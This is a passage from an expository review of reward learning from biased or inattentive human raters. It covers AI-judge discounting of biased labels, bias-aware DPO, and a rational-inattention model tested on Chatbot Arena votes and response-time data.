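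At $\Delta = 0$ both logistic terms equal one half, so the slope is $(3\beta_B - 1)/2$. The loss is convex, so its minimum is at a positive $\Delta$ exactly when this slope is negative, which requires $\beta_B < 1/3$. The fitted gap is −1.1 with $\beta_B = 1$ and about −0.6 with $\beta_B = 0.5$, so the biased answer scores higher in both cases. With $\beta_B = 0.047$, the value for $D = 0.5$, the gap is about +2.5. If there were five biased labels for each correct one, $\beta_B$ would have to be below 1/5.

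The coefficient $\beta$ no longer models rationality, because no rater could choose according to the formula. At $\Delta = 2.5$, it gives the correct answer a probability of 92% and the biased one 47%, which add up to 139%. The coefficient now works as a weight on each label, which may be sensible.

### What the judge has to know

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the gambler's fallacy. The other, which they call CogBias, has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct and a biased answer and, without using human raters, marked the biased one as preferred three times out of four by default. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a language model on its scores. The table shows how often the trained models gave the correct answer.

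| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or random $\beta$ | About 2% | About 9–10% |
| $\beta$ set by the AI judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Without this training, the language model answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. Training with a fixed $\beta$ was much worse than no training: 75% of the labels were biased, but about 98% of the resulting answers were. The judge's discounting prevented this and clearly improved on the untrained model. On BRU, the gain over the untrained model was 8.3 points, which was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. The method also worked on CogBias when biased labels outnumbered correct ones five to one, giving 53.5% correct answers.

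In these datasets, the less biased answer always counts as correct, so a judge that can identify the more biased of two answers can also identify the correct one. On BRU, the judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, scored the biased answer as more biased in 98% of pairs. It would be simpler to train on the judge's choices and ignore the raters. The experiments compared the method only with fixed and random values of $\beta$, so they don't show whether the biased labels contributed anything.

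On CogBias, the judge was a small model, Mistral 7B, and it picked out the biased answer on 82% of pairs, with some help from labeled data. For each of the 29 biases, the researchers used 20 examples with known answers (580 in total) to check whether the judge tended to point the wrong way, and reversed its scores if it did. They also chose $\theta$ and $k$ by how well the reward model separated correct from biased choices in held-out data.

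The gain over a fixed $\beta$ depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. This fits the formula, because a judge that cannot tell the answers apart gives both kinds of label a similar $\beta$, and the model then follows the majority of labels. A poor judge did no further damage, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but a model that was right only about 2% of the time could hardly have got worse. If the judge gave the correct labels in our example $D = 0.5$ and the biased ones $D = 0.3$, the fitted gap would move from −1.1 to about −4.9.

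They also tested a version that used only how likely the question was to provoke bias, not which answer the rater had chosen. Its accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed $\beta$. Every BRU question had a biased majority, which a single $\beta$ per question can't overturn, so this result is weaker evidence against difficulty-based methods like that of Singhal and colleagues than it appears. Difficulty-based discounting helps when raters are mostly right about something elsewhere in the data, which this test did not allow.

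Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the method by limiting it to errors that psychologists have long studied. This defense is convincing for the Linda problem, where probability theory settles the matter, but less so when a rater prefers a warm answer to a blunt one, because the model would then be deciding what the rater ought to want.

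### Learning from a biased choice

Discounting a label loses most of its information. The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggested interpreting biased choices instead, which is possible when the observer knows the person's bias.

Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 1, and raters overvalue B by a further 1.5 because it sounds confident. B then wins $\sigma(2.5) = 92\%$ of the votes. A judge that detects the confident tone might give every vote for B a score of $D = 0.5$, and so $\beta = 0.047$. B gets about 12 votes for each vote for A, but those 12 together count for only $12 \times 0.047 \approx 0.6$ of a vote for A, so A gets the higher reward. An observer who knew the size of the bias would subtract 1.5 from the observed gap of 2.5 and correctly find B better by 1.

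Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, put such a term into direct preference optimization. The developer names an attribute, such as length or formatting, and rater $k$ prefers the first answer with probability

$$\sigma\big((r_1 - r_0) + b_k(g_1 - g_0)\big),$$

where $g$ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and $b_k$ is the rater's bias toward it. Training estimates the biases along with the policy. If two answers have equal rewards and $b_k = 1$, a vote for the answer with the attribute pulls on the policy with a strength of 0.27, and a vote against it with a strength of 0.73. A choice that goes against a rater's bias is better evidence of quality, and the formula counts it as such.

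Ferrara and colleagues prove that one can estimate from votes how biased raters are relative to one another, but not how much bias they all share. The same ambiguity arose when we added a term for length. They resolve it by adopting the convention that, by default, the trained model uses the attribute about as often as it did before training. A developer can choose a different target rate.

In a test with 60 simulated raters, answers were signed, and most raters favored names associated with women. DPO raised the share of such names from 50% to 96% in a small model, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. The starting model was balanced by design, so the share should have stayed near 50%. With 227 real raters, DPO lengthened answers by an average of 96 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, because some of the raters' preference for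 longer answers may have been justified.

### Differences that raters don't notice

Developers can only name biases they know about. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers the more general problem that examining two answers properly takes effort, and raters put more effort into some comparisons than others.

The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention. A person decides how much to find out before choosing, and maximizes their expected payoff minus $\kappa I$. Here $I$ is the amount of information their choice reflects about the options, and $\kappa$ is the cost of each unit. The solution has a familiar form. For given facts, the log-odds of choosing the first option, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are

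$$\eta + \beta\Delta, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\kappa},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in payoff. The default $\eta$ reflects which option the person tends to choose regardless of these facts. The rationality coefficient is thus the inverse of the cost of paying attention. Xing adopts the formula as a simplified description of raters, lets $\beta$ and $\eta$ differ between comparisons, and includes the effects of order and format in $\eta$. The reward of interest is the one a rater would assign after considering everything relevant.

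Xing distinguishes two reasons a vote can be close to 50%, which are that the answers are about equally good or that the difference between them is hard to spot. If two answers differ by 0.2 and raters examine them with $\beta = 1$, the better one wins 55% of the votes. It also wins 55% if the answers differ by 4 and $\beta = 0.05$, as might happen when one of two fluent answers contains a dangerous error deep in a technical passage. The standard model assigns a gap of 0.2 in both cases.

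The reason a comparison is difficult matters for methods that lower $\beta$ on difficult comparisons. A lower $\beta$ is correct when the difference between the options is hard to notice. But if the options are close in value, the standard model is already right, and a lower $\beta$ would exaggerate the gap between them. An estimate of difficulty based on how often raters disagree would not distinguish these two cases.

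Overcoming hidden differences by collecting more votes can take many votes, because the information in each vote shrinks with the square of $\beta$. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of votes needed to tell which answer is better. For a gap of 4 and a 5% chance of error, the bound is one vote at $\beta = 1$ and 82 at $\beta = 0.05$. Getting raters to look more closely can therefore help far more than adding raters. This also supports assisted evaluation, if the assistance draws attention to the differences that matter.

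### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

A model with a fixed $\beta$ always ranks the majority's choice first when there are only two answers. With three answers, raters' uneven attention can make the model rank two of them in the wrong order, even though raters get every comparison right on average.

In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There is no default, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the differences between the other pairs. Perhaps C gives a wrong dose, which stands out next to B because both list doses in a table, whereas A explains them in prose. The table below uses one of the scales for which Xing confirms the reversal, and assumes the same number of votes on each pair.

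| Pair | True gap | $\beta$ | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The votes imply an A–C gap of $0.4 + 2 = 2.4$ through B, but 0.4 from the direct comparison. No set of scores can match both, so the fitted gap falls in between, with C at 0, A at about 0.98 and B at about 1.11. B ranks above A because its easy victory over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

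Unlimited votes on the same mixture of pairs would not correct this ranking, but making comparisons of A and B twice as common as each of the others would, by ranking A first. The learned ranking thus depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. Xing proves that for any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. The 60% for A over B fits a true gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.4$ and no default, but it also fits a true gap of −1 with the same $\beta$ and a default of 0.8 in favor of A. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's result in another setting, where attention and defaults make up the unknown planner.

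If we can rule out defaults, the votes determine which answer in each pair is better, though still not by how much. In the three-answer example, following the majorities gives the correct order of A, B and C, which the Bradley-Terry fit does not. But ruling out defaults means assuming that raters don't lean toward a familiar format or the answer they saw first.

### Evidence from votes and response times

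If raters' attention varies in this way, real votes should contain more inconsistencies like the one among A, B and C than chance would produce. Xing looked for them in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the log-odds, measured by squared size. Votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model gave 2.5% on average, and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. A single score per language model therefore doesn't fully explain the votes ($p = 0.008$).

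The misfit is small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes on different prompts can produce the same pattern if, for example, one model is better at code and another at poetry. The result also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side ($p = 0.06$). The study does not show that the published ranking puts any two models in the wrong order.

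A developer needs a measurement besides the vote to separate attention from reward. Xing suggests response times and examines an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in quality between the bars. The fitted $\beta$ varied by a factor of six between people, from 0.45 to 2.70. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. The response time carried a little information about the size of the gap (0.035 bits), and a single choice carried almost none.

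At a given gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as for one full step in the true gap. Xing notes that people may also look longer at an option because they are already leaning toward it.

These results make it reasonable to record how long raters take, which is easy to do. But the bars were fully visible, whereas an error in a long technical answer can be hard to find. A rater who struggles to find a large difference may take as long as one weighing two equally good answers, and a rater who misses the difference may answer quickly. Testing whether response times can distinguish these cases would require written answers with known flaws, some obvious and some well hidden.
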